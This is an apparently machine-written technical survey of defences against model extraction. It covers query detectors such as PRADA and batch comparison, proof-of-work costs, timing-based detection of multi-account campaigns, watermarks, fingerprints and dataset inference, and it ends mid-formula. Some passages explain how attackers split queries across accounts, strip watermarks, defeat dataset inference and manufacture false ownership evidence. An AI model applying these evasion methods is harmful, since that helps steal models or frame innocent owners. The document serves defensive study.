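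A test of such a defence needs several controls. The usual one is a student trained without the target. Another student, trained on clean answers, shows how much the defence reduces what a student learns. For classifiers, a copy trained on hard labels shows whether altering the probabilities has any advantage over withholding them. For language models, Savani and colleagues also shuffled the harm scores among the tokens and randomly reversed their signs, to test whether a defence works by choosing harmful tokens or just by adding noise.

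The harm to customers needs equally careful measurement. Altered probabilities can give a clinic a false warning even when the top class stays the same, and an altered reasoning trace can be nonsense even when the final answer is right. A fair test would check the decisions customers make from the probabilities, have people judge the traces, and count the extra time and retries. It would report these harms at several strengths of the defence, alongside the accuracy of the best copy any attacker produced. The provider would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the interface, because even a minor option, such as letting customers write the first word of the output, can undo the protection.

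## Whether copying can be detected from the queries

If a provider could tell attackers from customers, it could refuse to answer attackers or alter their answers without affecting customers. A single query is rarely enough to identify an attacker, so detectors examine a stream of queries, usually all those from one account.

Detection is a statistical test. Let T be a batch of queries, and let h(T) be 1 if the test raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The provider wants to

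maximise Pr[ h(T) = 1 ] when T comes from an attacker

subject to Pr[ h(T) = 1 ] ≤ α when T comes from an honest user

The first probability is the detection rate, the second is the false positive rate, and α is the highest false positive rate the provider will accept. A provider has plenty of past queries from honest users but may never have seen the attack it is trying to detect. Most detectors therefore measure how much a batch of queries differs from ordinary traffic, so an alarm shows only that the queries are unusual.

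### PRADA: distances between queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector that uses the distances between a client's queries. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the researchers expected distances between honest queries to do the same. Many attacks at the time started with a few real pictures and made new ones by changing them in steps of fixed size, so the same distance recurred. One attack changes each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, so each new picture is √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8 away from the one it came from, unless some pixels are already at their limit. A histogram of the distances would show a spike at 2.8 instead of a bell curve.

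PRADA works in four steps:

1. When a client sends a picture, PRADA finds the class the target gives it and measures the distance to the nearest stored picture from that client in the same class.
2. It adds the distance to a list. To save memory, it stores the picture itself only if it is far enough from those already stored.
3. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and measures how well the rest fit a normal distribution.
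4. If the fit falls below a threshold δ, PRADA raises an alarm.

The measure of fit is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ a_i d_(i))² / Σ (d_i − d̄)²

Here d_(i) is the *i*-th smallest distance, d̄ is the mean distance, and the a_i are fixed constants derived from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution well.

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a digit classifier and a traffic-sign classifier. They used two older attacks, by Tramèr and colleagues and by Papernot and colleagues, and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. The table shows how many queries each attack made before PRADA detected it.

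| Target and threshold | False positive rate | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attack changed how it chose queries. The Papernot attack, for example, began generating pictures after 100 queries on digits and 430 on traffic signs. According to the paper's abstract, PRADA detects all prior attacks with no false alarms. That holds for the two older attacks, but on traffic signs PRADA missed T-RND at the only threshold that gave no false alarms.

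The false positive rates come from simulated users, each of whom sent 6,000 pictures drawn at random from a data set. Juuti and colleagues divided these queries into chunks of 50 and measured the share of chunks that set off the alarm. A user who sends 6,000 queries therefore has 120 chances to set it off. At a rate of 0.1% per chunk, about 11% of such users would do so at least once if the chunks were independent.

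Real users also send related pictures rather than random ones. A self-driving car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, so some of its pictures are very similar to each other and others are very different. When the researchers simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 pictures, the 0.94 threshold produced many false alarms. The 0.1% in the table excludes this test. Since 0.94 was the only threshold that caught T-RND, the defense would have to miss that attack or be unusable for self-driving cars, an obvious use of a traffic-sign classifier.

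PRADA is also much weaker against attacks that send natural pictures, such as Knockoff Nets. These attacks use existing photographs instead of altering earlier queries, so they don't leave a spike in the distances between queries. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated Knockoff Nets by sending pictures of clothing to a digit classifier and CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and found PRADA insensitive to the attack. PRADA measures how a client's queries relate to one another and doesn't check whether they suit the model's task.

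### Comparing whole batches of text

Detectors for language models need another measure of distance, because pixel differences have no direct equivalent in text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each query into an embedding that represents its meaning. They then compare a batch of 1,500 new queries with batches of past honest ones, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

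MMD² = average similarity within the honest batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. If the new batch is of the same kind, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60, or zero. If the new queries come from a template, their similarity to one another might be 0.50 while their similarity to honest queries stays at 0.30, and the result is 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.60, or 0.20. The researchers compare honest batches with each other and set the alarm threshold at the value that 95% of the results fall below.

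The test covered 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones, across four kinds of attack. The method flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch made up entirely of attack queries. It also caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the queries were attack queries, and 59.0% of those in which 5% were. PRADA, adapted to the same test, flagged 7.3% of honest batches and only 77.8% of pure attack batches. In its original form, PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so it could not tell them apart on this kind of text.

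Liu, Guo and Dong also tried attacks that favoured queries resembling ordinary traffic. In one setting, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the accuracy of the stolen copy also fell, from 76% to 67%. This suggests that disguising the queries makes the copy less accurate, though the researchers tested only two such attacks on one task and say that stronger ones are possible.

The method also needs reference data that is free of attacks. When attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly honest reference set, the false positive rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%. A provider can't be sure that nobody was copying its model when it collected the reference data.

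The "normal" queries may have made the test too easy. Many came from data sets with a narrow purpose, such as film reviews, while some of the attack queries came from Wikipedia. Honest customers of a real service differ from each other at least as much as these two groups of queries do. For example, a hospital that sends only medical questions could look very different from the average customer, and this kind of test can't distinguish such a customer from someone copying the model.

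### Making suspicious users do more work

A provider that isn't sure who is copying its model can make suspicious queries require more computation from the user instead of refusing them. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, require each user's computer to solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer has to find an ending that makes the hash of the whole string start with *k* zeros. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of seemingly random bits, so the only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2^*k* attempts on average. The server can check a solution by computing one hash.

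Each extra zero doubles the expected work, so 10 zeros take about 1,000 attempts and 17 take about 131,000. The server sets *k* according to how much the user's queries have revealed so far. It estimates this by having a group of models trained on the owner's data vote on each query. An answer reveals little about the training data when the models all agree and more when they disagree, so the user's total rises faster when they disagree.

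Dziedzic and colleagues tested the defence with eight attacks on four data sets. Attackers' totals rose up to seven times as fast as honest users' did. The puzzles multiplied the computing effort of an attack by up to 100, and that of honest users' queries by up to two. The answers don't change, so the service stays as accurate. A false alarm also does less harm than it would if the service banned suspects, because an innocent user only has to wait longer.

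These are upper limits, and the honest users in the experiments sent random pictures of the kind the model was built for. An attacker with similar pictures should accumulate costs at close to the honest rate, since the voting models would agree on most of them. A likely example is the attack by Jagielski and colleagues that combined a few labelled photographs with many unlabelled ones, which also needs very few queries. An honest user with unusual pictures would incur higher costs.

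Whether a hundredfold increase stops anyone depends on how long an ordinary puzzle takes. If it took a tenth of a second, 50,000 queries would require about an hour and a half on one machine. The increase would raise that to just under six days, which is a nuisance but not much of an obstacle to a company that trains models. The defence also must keep a separate total for each user, so it works only if the provider knows which queries come from the same person.

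### A theoretical limit on watching queries

Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proves that for some models no efficient detector of PRADA's type can work, although a better detector might fix PRADA's failure on natural pictures. The theorem covers *observational defences*, which try to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches attackers and prevents them from copying the model.

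The theorem applies to any model that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. (A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input, and "polynomial" means that its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features.) If a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient observational defence for such a model can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness.

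That problem is learning parity with noise. Suppose someone has a secret string of bits, such as 101. Each example consists of a random string and an extra bit, which is 1 if the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For the random string 110, both strings have a 1 only in the first place, so the extra bit is 1. With enough clean examples, school algebra recovers the secret. If some of the extra bits are wrong at random, no known method recovers a long secret in a reasonable time. Karchmer's theorem assumes *subexponential* hardness, meaning that the problem stays hard even for algorithms allowed somewhat more than polynomial time.

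The proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which studies whether someone can learn from experiments that a rival is watching. The learner hides each query under a mask made from random examples, secret bits and noise. Without the secret bits, no one can efficiently tell the masked queries from random inputs unless the assumption about noisy parities is false. The learner knows the secret bits, so it can still use the answers. For decision trees, it can't decode each answer separately, but it can use the full set to find which small groups of features are most closely related to the output, and that is enough to build a good approximation.

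Suppose a model's owner monitors the queries, and honest clients are free to send random inputs. The monitor can't distinguish the masked queries from those inputs, so it can't block them without also blocking honest clients. A better monitor doesn't help unless it can solve the parity problem.

The theorem is less informative about services whose honest queries are far from random. Random pixels look like static, and a photograph classifier could reject them without affecting honest users. Karchmer extends the masking method to some cases where the features aren't evenly random, but the features must still vary independently, and the model must depend on very few of them. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph don't vary independently, and neither do the words in a sentence. A polynomial number of queries can also be far more than any attacker could make. The result rules out a general guarantee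 for this type of defence, but it doesn't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular service.

PRADA and the batch comparison by Liu, Guo and Dong are both observational defences. Several real defences fall outside the class:

- Altering every user's answers doesn't depend on identifying the attacker.
- Proof of work raises the price of queries without having to catch anyone, although an attacker whose queries look random should pay no more than an honest user whose queries really are random.
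- Payment records, network addresses and the timing of requests are evidence about the sender rather than the content of the queries.

Karchmer also shows that if a defence could confine attackers to queries that look honest, the model would be provably safe as long as it was hard to learn from honest queries alone. But Knockoff Nets made good copies of image classifiers from random, unaltered photographs, so that condition may often fail in practice.

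### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can flag more innocent users than guilty ones, because so few users are guilty. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are copying the model. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 900 of the attackers. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,000 accounts, or 999, so slightly more than half of the flagged accounts are innocent.

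The share of alarms that are correct, known as the *precision*, is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of accounts that are copying, t is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. With t at 90%, the results are:

| Accounts copying, per million | False positive rate | Guilty accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
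| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

Reducing the false positive rate matters much more for precision than raising the detection rate. In the second row, a detection rate of 100% would improve precision only from 47% to 50%.

Published false-alarm rates also aren't usually per account. The 0.3% reported by Liu, Guo and Dong applies to one batch of 1,500 queries, so an honest customer who sends 15,000 queries is tested ten times. If the results were independent, 3% of such customers would get at least one false alarm. That would be nearly 30,000 of the 999,000 honest accounts if they all sent that many queries. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably set off the alarm repeatedly, so fewer honest customers would be flagged, but each of them would get worse service.

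A second test can help a great deal. Suppose that, among the accounts flagged by the first test, it flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the innocent users. That would leave 810 attackers and about 10 innocent users flagged. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. A hospital that asks unusual questions might fail any test based on content, so the second test should rely on something else, such as payment details or a conversation with the customer.

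### One attacker with many accounts

Splitting the work among accounts weakens any test that judges each account separately. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, describes the strength of the evidence against an account roughly as

z = ε√v

where *v* is the number of queries the account has sent, ε is how much the average query stands out, and *z* is the account's distance from normal behaviour in standard deviations. If ε is 0.05, one account that sends 10,000 queries reaches a *z* of 5, which chance almost never produces. If 100 accounts send 100 queries each, each one reaches only 0.5, and about three in ten honest accounts would score higher than that by chance.

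The experiments by Liu, Guo and Dong also show that a test becomes much weaker with less data. When attack queries made up a tenth of each batch, detection on five of their pairings fell from 93.6% with batches of 1,500 queries to 4.8% with batches of 100.

The provider can still recover the evidence if it combines the right 100 accounts, which gives 100 × 0.5 / √100, or 5 again. Adding 900 honest accounts lowers the result to 50 / √1,000, or about 1.6, which is unremarkable. Testing every possible group wouldn't work either, because with so many groups some would look suspicious by chance. The provider needs some other reason to think that certain accounts belong together.

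Shared payment methods, network addresses or devices can supply that reason. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes tracing one campaign against the company's Claude models through request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Khilar's method uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer finishes.

The method relies on the software that shares out requests among accounts. If eight programs take turns using 40 accounts, and each waits for one answer before sending the next request, no more than eight requests are ever in progress. When one account goes quiet, another soon becomes busy. Khilar measures this with the ratio

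R = Var(N) / Σ Var(X_i)

where X_i is the number of requests in progress on account *i* and N is the total for the group. Accounts with unrelated owners give an R of about 1, because their ups and downs don't cancel out. If the eight programs are each busy 80% of the time and pick accounts at random, R is about 0.2.

Timing works best after another test has identified part of a group. Starting from 20% of a group's accounts, Khilar ranked all the other accounts on a service by how well their timing fitted. For several types of software, a randomly chosen member of the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time after 20 minutes of traffic. Other types gave weaker results, in one case no better than chance.

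These percentages need the same care as false positive rates. If a member outranks an outsider 95% of the time, then on average 5% of outsiders rank above a given member, which is about 50,000 of 999,000 honest accounts. In one of Khilar's tests with 703 accounts, a group scored 94%, but its members filled only 72% of the top n places in the ranking, where n is the size of the group.

The provider can also test accounts it already suspects by delaying the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second. If a second account's requests tend to arrive later when the first account's answers are delayed, the same software is probably running both. Because the provider randomized the delays itself, it can calculate exactly how often chance alone would produce such a pattern. In Khilar's test, the delays added 76 milliseconds to the average answer.

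Shared software isn't evidence of copying, however, because a company that spreads its own work over several accounts produces the same patterns as an attacker. Khilar included such a company in the experiments for that reason. Khilar also proves that some ways of dividing requests among accounts produce timings identical to those of honest users, so a timing test that wrongly flags 0.1% of those users would catch at most 0.1% of the campaigns that divide requests this way.

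### How much of this was tested on real traffic

PRADA's honest users were simulated, and Liu, Guo and Dong ran their detector offline on public data sets. For one of their four kinds of attack, the normal queries were medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The attack queries came from the researchers' own reproductions of published methods.

Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), an earlier paper on detection from content, also used WildChat. Its consumer chats differ from the traffic that businesses send through an API, and it identifies users only approximately, by hashed IP addresses. Colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the traffic tested, far more than on a real service. According to Khilar's later paper, the content test identified 12% to 31% of a campaign's accounts, and 94% to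 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluding.

That precision would fall sharply at realistic base rates. Suppose a test catches 20% of colluding accounts with 95% precision when those accounts make up a fifth of the total. Its false positive rate is then about 0.26%. If only one account in a thousand is colluding, the same test has a precision of about 7%.

The timing study comes closest to real conditions. It used 2.2 million requests from three hours of activity on Chutes, a service that runs AI models for customers. Khilar had added most of the campaigns to the log. The method correctly classified 10 of the 11 added groups, and at least 96% of random groups of real accounts raised no alarm. A false positive rate of up to 4% would be far too high for searching a whole service. Attempts to find one type of added group without any starting accounts also failed on this log.

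The method also found two real groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that seemed to take turns sending requests. Khilar found one of them only by searching again after seeing the first results. Nobody has shown whether either group was copying a model or passing on requests from ordinary customers. The study is a preprint by one researcher, who recorded 68 predictions in advance, 52 of which proved correct.

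None of these studies tested a detector on a confirmed copying campaign in a real provider's logs. AI companies run their own classifiers and ban accounts, but they don't publish their methods, so outsiders can't check how many innocent users the classifiers flag. According to Khilar, the most important missing evidence is a count, from a real provider's logs, of how often honest users coordinate their accounts. Without that count, nobody can say what share of a service's linked accounts belongs to attackers.

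## Whether a stolen model can be proved stolen

An owner who can't prevent copying by altering the model's answers or detecting the people who collect them can still try to prove afterwards that a competitor's model is a copy. There are three kinds of technical evidence. A *watermark* is a signal that the owner places in the model or its outputs, such as a secret wrong answer to a particular picture. A *fingerprint* is a trait the model already has, such as a set of mistakes that its copies share and other models don't. *Dataset inference* tests whether a suspect model responds differently to the owner's private training data than to data it has never seen.

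All three must meet the same demands. The evidence must survive copying, which produces a new network with new weights. It must also survive attempts to remove it, and it must be absent from the models of people who copied nothing. A watermark also changes the model, so it can make the answers worse for honest customers.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe a general procedure for testing such evidence. Before any dispute, the owner draws up a list of *trigger inputs* and the answers that identify the model. The owner then publishes a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the list and the model. This works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the list from it and the owner can't change the list later. In a dispute, a judge opens the list, sends the triggers to the suspect model and calculates

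match rate = triggers that get the listed answer / all triggers

The judge accepts the claim if the match rate is above a threshold T and the commitment is older than any the suspect can produce. In most schemes, the owner's model must also pass the same test.

### Why early watermarks vanish in a copy

Some early watermarks hide a message in the model's weights. Uchida and colleagues, for example, trained a network so that a calculation on one layer's weights would reveal the message. This can identify a stolen file, although retraining can erase the message and reading it requires access to the suspect model's weights. It is useless against extraction, because a substitute gets its weights from its own training and the target's answers don't contain the message.

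In 2018, Adi and colleagues put a watermark in the model's behaviour. The owner chooses pictures unrelated to the task, gives each a random label, and trains the model on them. A bird classifier might learn to label one abstract painting a heron. An exact copy of the model would give the painting the same label. But an extraction attacker who sends only photographs of birds never gets the model's label for the painting, so the substitute model is not trained to reproduce it.

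A linear model shows how a stolen copy can lack the original's watermark. Suppose the target computes 2x₁ + 5x₂, ordinary inputs always have x₂ = 0, and the owner has hidden the watermark in the second weight. Queries at (1, 0) and (2, 0) return 2 and 4, which reveal the first weight and nothing about the second. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for linear models in *Class-feature Watermark*. In a deep network, the same units respond to many kinds of input, so the copy may inherit part of a watermark.

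### Watermarks that survive copying

One solution is to put the watermark in the answers that the attacker collects. DAWN, which Szyller and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a secret key to pick a small share of queries, returns wrong answers to them and records both. An attacker who trains a model on these answers therefore trains it on the watermark too. DAWN treats nearly identical inputs the same way, because otherwise an attacker could alter a picture slightly, see the answer change and discard both versions.

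Liu and colleagues found that copies gave at least 76% of DAWN's altered answers on CIFAR-10, while independent models gave at most 1%. On ten classes of ImageNet, copies gave at least 82% and independent models at most 3%. But they made these copies by retraining the target on its own answers, which an extraction attacker couldn't do. A substitute built from scratch might give the altered answers less often.

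DAWN also gives honest customers wrong answers. If a service altered one answer in 200, an attacker who sent 25,000 queries would collect about 125 triggers, enough to test whether a model was stolen. An honest customer who sent as many queries would get about 125 extra errors.

Jia and colleagues' *entangled watermark* (EWE, 2021) ties the watermark to the model's normal task. The owner takes ordinary pictures of one class, adds a small pattern and trains the model to assign them to another class. An extra term in the training loss makes the network represent the marked pictures much as it represents ordinary ones. The same units then process both, so a substitute model that learns the task also tends to learn the watermark.

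Xiao and colleagues compared four watermarks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using two extraction attacks with 25,000 queries each. The match rates below are for an unmarked model, the marked target and the extracted copies. The unmarked model was 93.6% accurate.

| Watermark | Unmarked model | Target | Copies | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 17.5% | 99.9% | 99.3–99.7% | 92.0% |
| MEA-Defender | 1.0% | 96.5% | 99.1–99.2% | 85.9% |
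| Blend | 1.5% | 99.9% | 39–43% | 93.6% |
| MBW | 10.0% | 100% | 10% | 73.8% |

The EWE and MEA-Defender watermarks survived extraction almost completely, but both made the target less accurate. Blend didn't reduce accuracy, but it lost more than half its strength. Copies of the MBW model matched its triggers no more often than the unmarked model did. EWE also failed on a data set of celebrity faces, where Liu and colleagues made a copy that matched only 2.0% of its triggers, while an independent model matched 3.7%.

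### Removing a watermark from the copy

An attacker who has copied a model has the copy's weights and can keep training it. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, studied how well watermarks in image classifiers withstand removal. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, summarise the result as showing that all watermarking schemes are brittle, because an attacker can remove the watermark without making the stolen model much less useful.

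Entangled watermarks should be harder to remove, since damaging the units they rely on also damages the model's performance. Xiao and colleagues tried eight existing removal methods on their marked CIFAR-10 targets, giving the attacker 5% of the ordinary data. No single method removed every watermark, but each watermark was removed by at least one. One method reduced EWE's match rate to 12.7%, another reduced MEA-Defender's to 6.8%, and a third reduced Blend's to 2.2%. An attacker who didn't know which watermark was present would have to try several methods without a way to check whether any had worked.

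The researchers then designed a more general attack called WRK. Each watermark in their test is made by changing an ordinary picture and giving it a new label, so the model must have a decision boundary between the original and the changed version. WRK disturbs these boundaries by training the model on heavily altered pictures with random labels, and moves the last layer's weights away from their old values. It reduced all four match rates to below 10%. The model with the EWE watermark lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy.

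Xiao and colleagues say that WRK reduced every watermark's match rate below that of an unmarked model. Their figures support this for EWE and MBW, but MEA-Defender still matched 7.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the unmarked model, and Blend matched 9.8%, compared with 1.5%. With 500 triggers, Blend would produce 49 matches, compared with about eight for the unmarked model. A badly damaged watermark can therefore still be useful evidence if the owner has enough triggers and knows how often models that weren't stolen match them.

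Their own watermark has no boundary of this kind for WRK to disturb. The owner gathers inputs from several unrelated classes and trains the model to put them all in one class. A model trained independently should assign them to many different classes. Two extra loss terms make the network's representations of these inputs more like those of ordinary data, which helps the watermark survive copying, and closer to one another, which helps it survive removal.

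| Task | Unmarked model | Copies | Copies after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12% | 88–94% | 75–79% |
| CIFAR-20 | 7% | 81–85% | 65–71% |
| ImageNette (photographs) | 11% | 83–87% | 73–77% |
| DBPedia (text) | 15% | 94–97% | 81–89% |
| Speech commands | 9% | 94–95% | 79–82% |

The paper's abstract gives a minimum of 70.15% after both attacks, but the lowest result is 64.67%, which is still far above the rate for an unmarked model.

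However, the scoring is more lenient than a simple match rate, because it counts inputs assigned either to the watermark's own class or to a second class where they tend to gather after removal. Xiao and colleagues say the second class is predictable. An owner would have to name it before the test, because choosing the fullest class afterwards would make a model that wasn't stolen look more like one that was. WRK is also an easy test for this watermark, since it targets a weakness the watermark was designed to avoid. An attack aimed at the cluster itself would be a better test.

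### How many matches are enough

Suppose an owner has 100 triggers and an innocent model has a 10% chance of matching each one. If the matches are independent, an innocent model would match 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3. A suspect with 30 matches is more than six standard deviations above that mean. The chance that an innocent model would match 30 or more is about one in 40 million, which looks decisive.

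The calculation holds only if 10% is the right match rate for this suspect. Independent models share many mistakes, and some innocent models will match more often than others. For Adi and colleagues' watermark, Liu and colleagues found innocent models that matched 10% of triggers on CIFAR-10, 15% on ImageNet and 25.7% on the celebrity faces. An innocent suspect with a true match rate of 25.7% has nearly a one in five chance of reaching 30 matches.

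The triggers may also be too similar to count as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose they form ten groups of ten, and any model treats all the pictures in a group alike. The expected number of matches is still 10, but an innocent model now needs to match only three groups to reach 30, which has a probability of 7%. In general, if the average correlation between two triggers is ρ, the variance is

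n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where *n* is the number of triggers and *p* is the chance of matching one. In this example ρ is only 0.09, but it multiplies the variance by ten. EWE's triggers are particularly likely to be correlated, because they all come from one class, have the same pattern and should get the same wrong answer.

A judge also has to choose the threshold. Liu and colleagues describe three options: the highest match rate among several innocent models, the lowest among several known copies, or the average of both groups. For Adi and colleagues' watermark on CIFAR-10, these thresholds are 10%, 48% and 29%. A suspect model with a 30% match rate would count as stolen under the first and third thresholds but not the second.

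Comparing the suspect with real innocent models is safer than relying on the formula. If the suspect is innocent and comparable to 99 other innocent models, it has a 1% chance of outscoring them all, however correlated the triggers are. With ten comparison models, the chance is 9%. This approach can't confirm a figure like one in 40 million, because nobody can train that many models. It also doesn't correct for testing many suspects. An owner who tested 500 innocent models at the 1% level would expect about five false matches.

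### Fingerprints from shared mistakes

A fingerprint doesn't require the owner to change the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy and can be made after the model is on sale. A method by Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum uses adversarial examples that fool the target and its copies but not other models. To make them, the owner trains some copies and some independent models, then adjusts each picture until it fools the copies but not the independent models.

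In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, copies matched at least 87% of this fingerprint and independent models at most 28%. The gap is wide, but 28% is a high baseline, and an independent model could match more if it resembled the target more closely than any the owner trained. Szyller and colleagues add that some fingerprints take a lot of computation to produce and that researchers haven't rigorously tested others against extraction.

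### Dataset inference

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, argue that a substitute should carry some trace of the owner's private data however the attacker made it, because it learns from the target, which learned from that data. They look for this trace in the *margin*, the distance between an example and the nearest decision boundary. Training tends to push boundaries away from the training examples, so those examples should have larger margins than new ones.

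They show how this works for a simple linear classifier. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1, some features that reveal the label, and a list **n** of *D* random numbers with variance σ² that reveal nothing. After one pass through the data, the model's weights on the random numbers are

w = y₁**n**₁ + y₂**n**₂ + … + y_m**n**_m

The margin of the first training example therefore includes **n**₁ multiplied by itself, which is Dσ² on average. A new example has no matching term in the weights, so the corresponding products average zero. This gives

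average margin on training examples − average margin on new examples = Dσ²

With a large training set, the random numbers in the other examples hide this difference for any single example, but averaging over many examples shows it. The owner reveals some private examples, measures the suspect model's margins on them and on public examples, and tests whether the averages differ. If the suspect model returns only labels, the owner can estimate a margin by moving an example in random directions until its label changes. Measuring 100 examples this way can take 30,000 queries.

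Maini and colleagues tested the method on four sets of images, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report more than 99% confidence in detecting theft after revealing only 50 private examples. The test has two possible results, "stolen" and "inconclusive", so it cannot show that a model was not stolen.

### When dataset inference accuses the innocent

Szyller and colleagues found that dataset inference can accuse someone who trained a model on different examples from the same kind of source. In the linear case, they calculate the probability of a false accusation as

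1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) )

where *m* is the size of the training set, *k* is the number of private examples the owner reveals, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50,000 training examples and *D* = 10, an owner who reveals 10,000 of them still has a 31% chance of accusing an innocent model.

The original theory assumed many more random features (*D* = 900 in its main example) and in effect used all the private data. The formula then gives almost no chance of a mistake. But if the owner reveals only 50 examples, the probability of a mistake is 37% even with *D* = 900. Szyller and colleagues also show that in their setting a model with 1,000 random features can't be more than about 62% accurate, so a large *D* implies a poor model.

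The 31% comes from a threshold halfway between the results expected for innocent models and for copies. In the same example, those two expected results are only one standard deviation apart, so an owner who chose a stricter threshold, one that falsely accused 1% of innocent models, would catch only about 9% of copies.

The researchers extended the argument to nonlinear models and confirmed in experiments that the label-only version wrongly flags models as stolen with high confidence. Liu and colleagues found the same problem. On CIFAR-10, where the test's result runs from 0 to 100%, a model that wasn't stolen scored 90% and a real copy scored 72.8%, so no threshold could separate the two correctly. Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, scored zero in an honest test with the celebrity faces, so the test doesn't flag every model.

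A result with 99% confidence can still be wrong, because the confidence means only that the difference in margins is unlikely to come from which examples the owner happened to draw. The difference might have a cause other than theft. For instance, if the owner's private photographs are clearer than the public ones, any good classifier would have larger margins on them.

Thieves can also evade the test. Szyller and colleagues trained a model directly on the stolen data, which should be the easiest case to detect, but added adversarial examples to even out the margins. The test failed to identify the model as stolen. The model's accuracy fell by about 6 to 13 percentage points, a considerable loss for someone who wants to sell it.

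### Manufactured evidence

The person claiming ownership may be dishonest. Liu and colleagues tested whether an accuser could claim a model they had nothing to do with, even when the accuser's timestamped commitment had to predate that model. The accuser trains a model for the same task, produces adversarial examples that fool many different models, and presents them as the trigger list for a watermark. The suspect's later model makes the same mistakes, so it seems to carry the accuser's watermark.

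The table gives the CIFAR-10 match rates when the accuser and the suspect used different data and different network designs.

| Evidence | Innocent models, highest | Real copies, lowest | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi watermark | 10% | 48% | 94% |
| EWE | 2% | 64% | 69% |
| DAWN | 1% | 76% | 69% |
| Lukas fingerprint | 28% | 87% | 94% |

For three of the four schemes, the innocent model appeared more likely to be stolen than the least similar real copy. The false claims also worked against Rekognition, which matched about 68% of the triggers, well above the strictest threshold for each of the four schemes. For CIFAR-10, producing the false triggers took about 14 minutes on one graphics chip, plus about three hours to train ten helper models. An accuser whose own model had only 75% accuracy could claim a model with 86% accuracy under the middle threshold. However, the accuser needed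 data similar to the suspect's, which might be impossible to get for rare medical images.

*FIT-Print* (2025) reports that three other fingerprinting methods are open to false claims and proposes targeted fingerprints as a remedy.

Without timestamps, the accuser could query the finished suspect model and look for its mistakes. A thief could also add a watermark to a stolen model and claim to be its owner. An earlier commitment from the real owner would settle that dispute, but Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had such a commitment.

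They suggest that judges train several independent models and run the triggers on them. If those models match too, the triggers are worthless as evidence. An accuser might defeat this test by making repeated claims to learn about the judge's models, so the judge would have to limit claims or charge for them. For some watermarks, the judge could instead choose the triggers before the owner trains the model, but every owner would then need a judge's help, including the great majority who never have a dispute.

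Suspects can partly protect themselves by training on adversarial examples. In one test this reduced the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which would still be above the 29% middle threshold for the Adi watermark. It also reduced the model's accuracy by about three percentage points, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

### Watermarks in text

A language model's owner can watermark the text the model writes. In the green-list method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), a secret function of the preceding tokens divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new token. The model adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens, so it picks them more often. A reader won't notice, but anyone with the secret function can count them:

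z = (G − γT) / √( γ(1 − γ)T )

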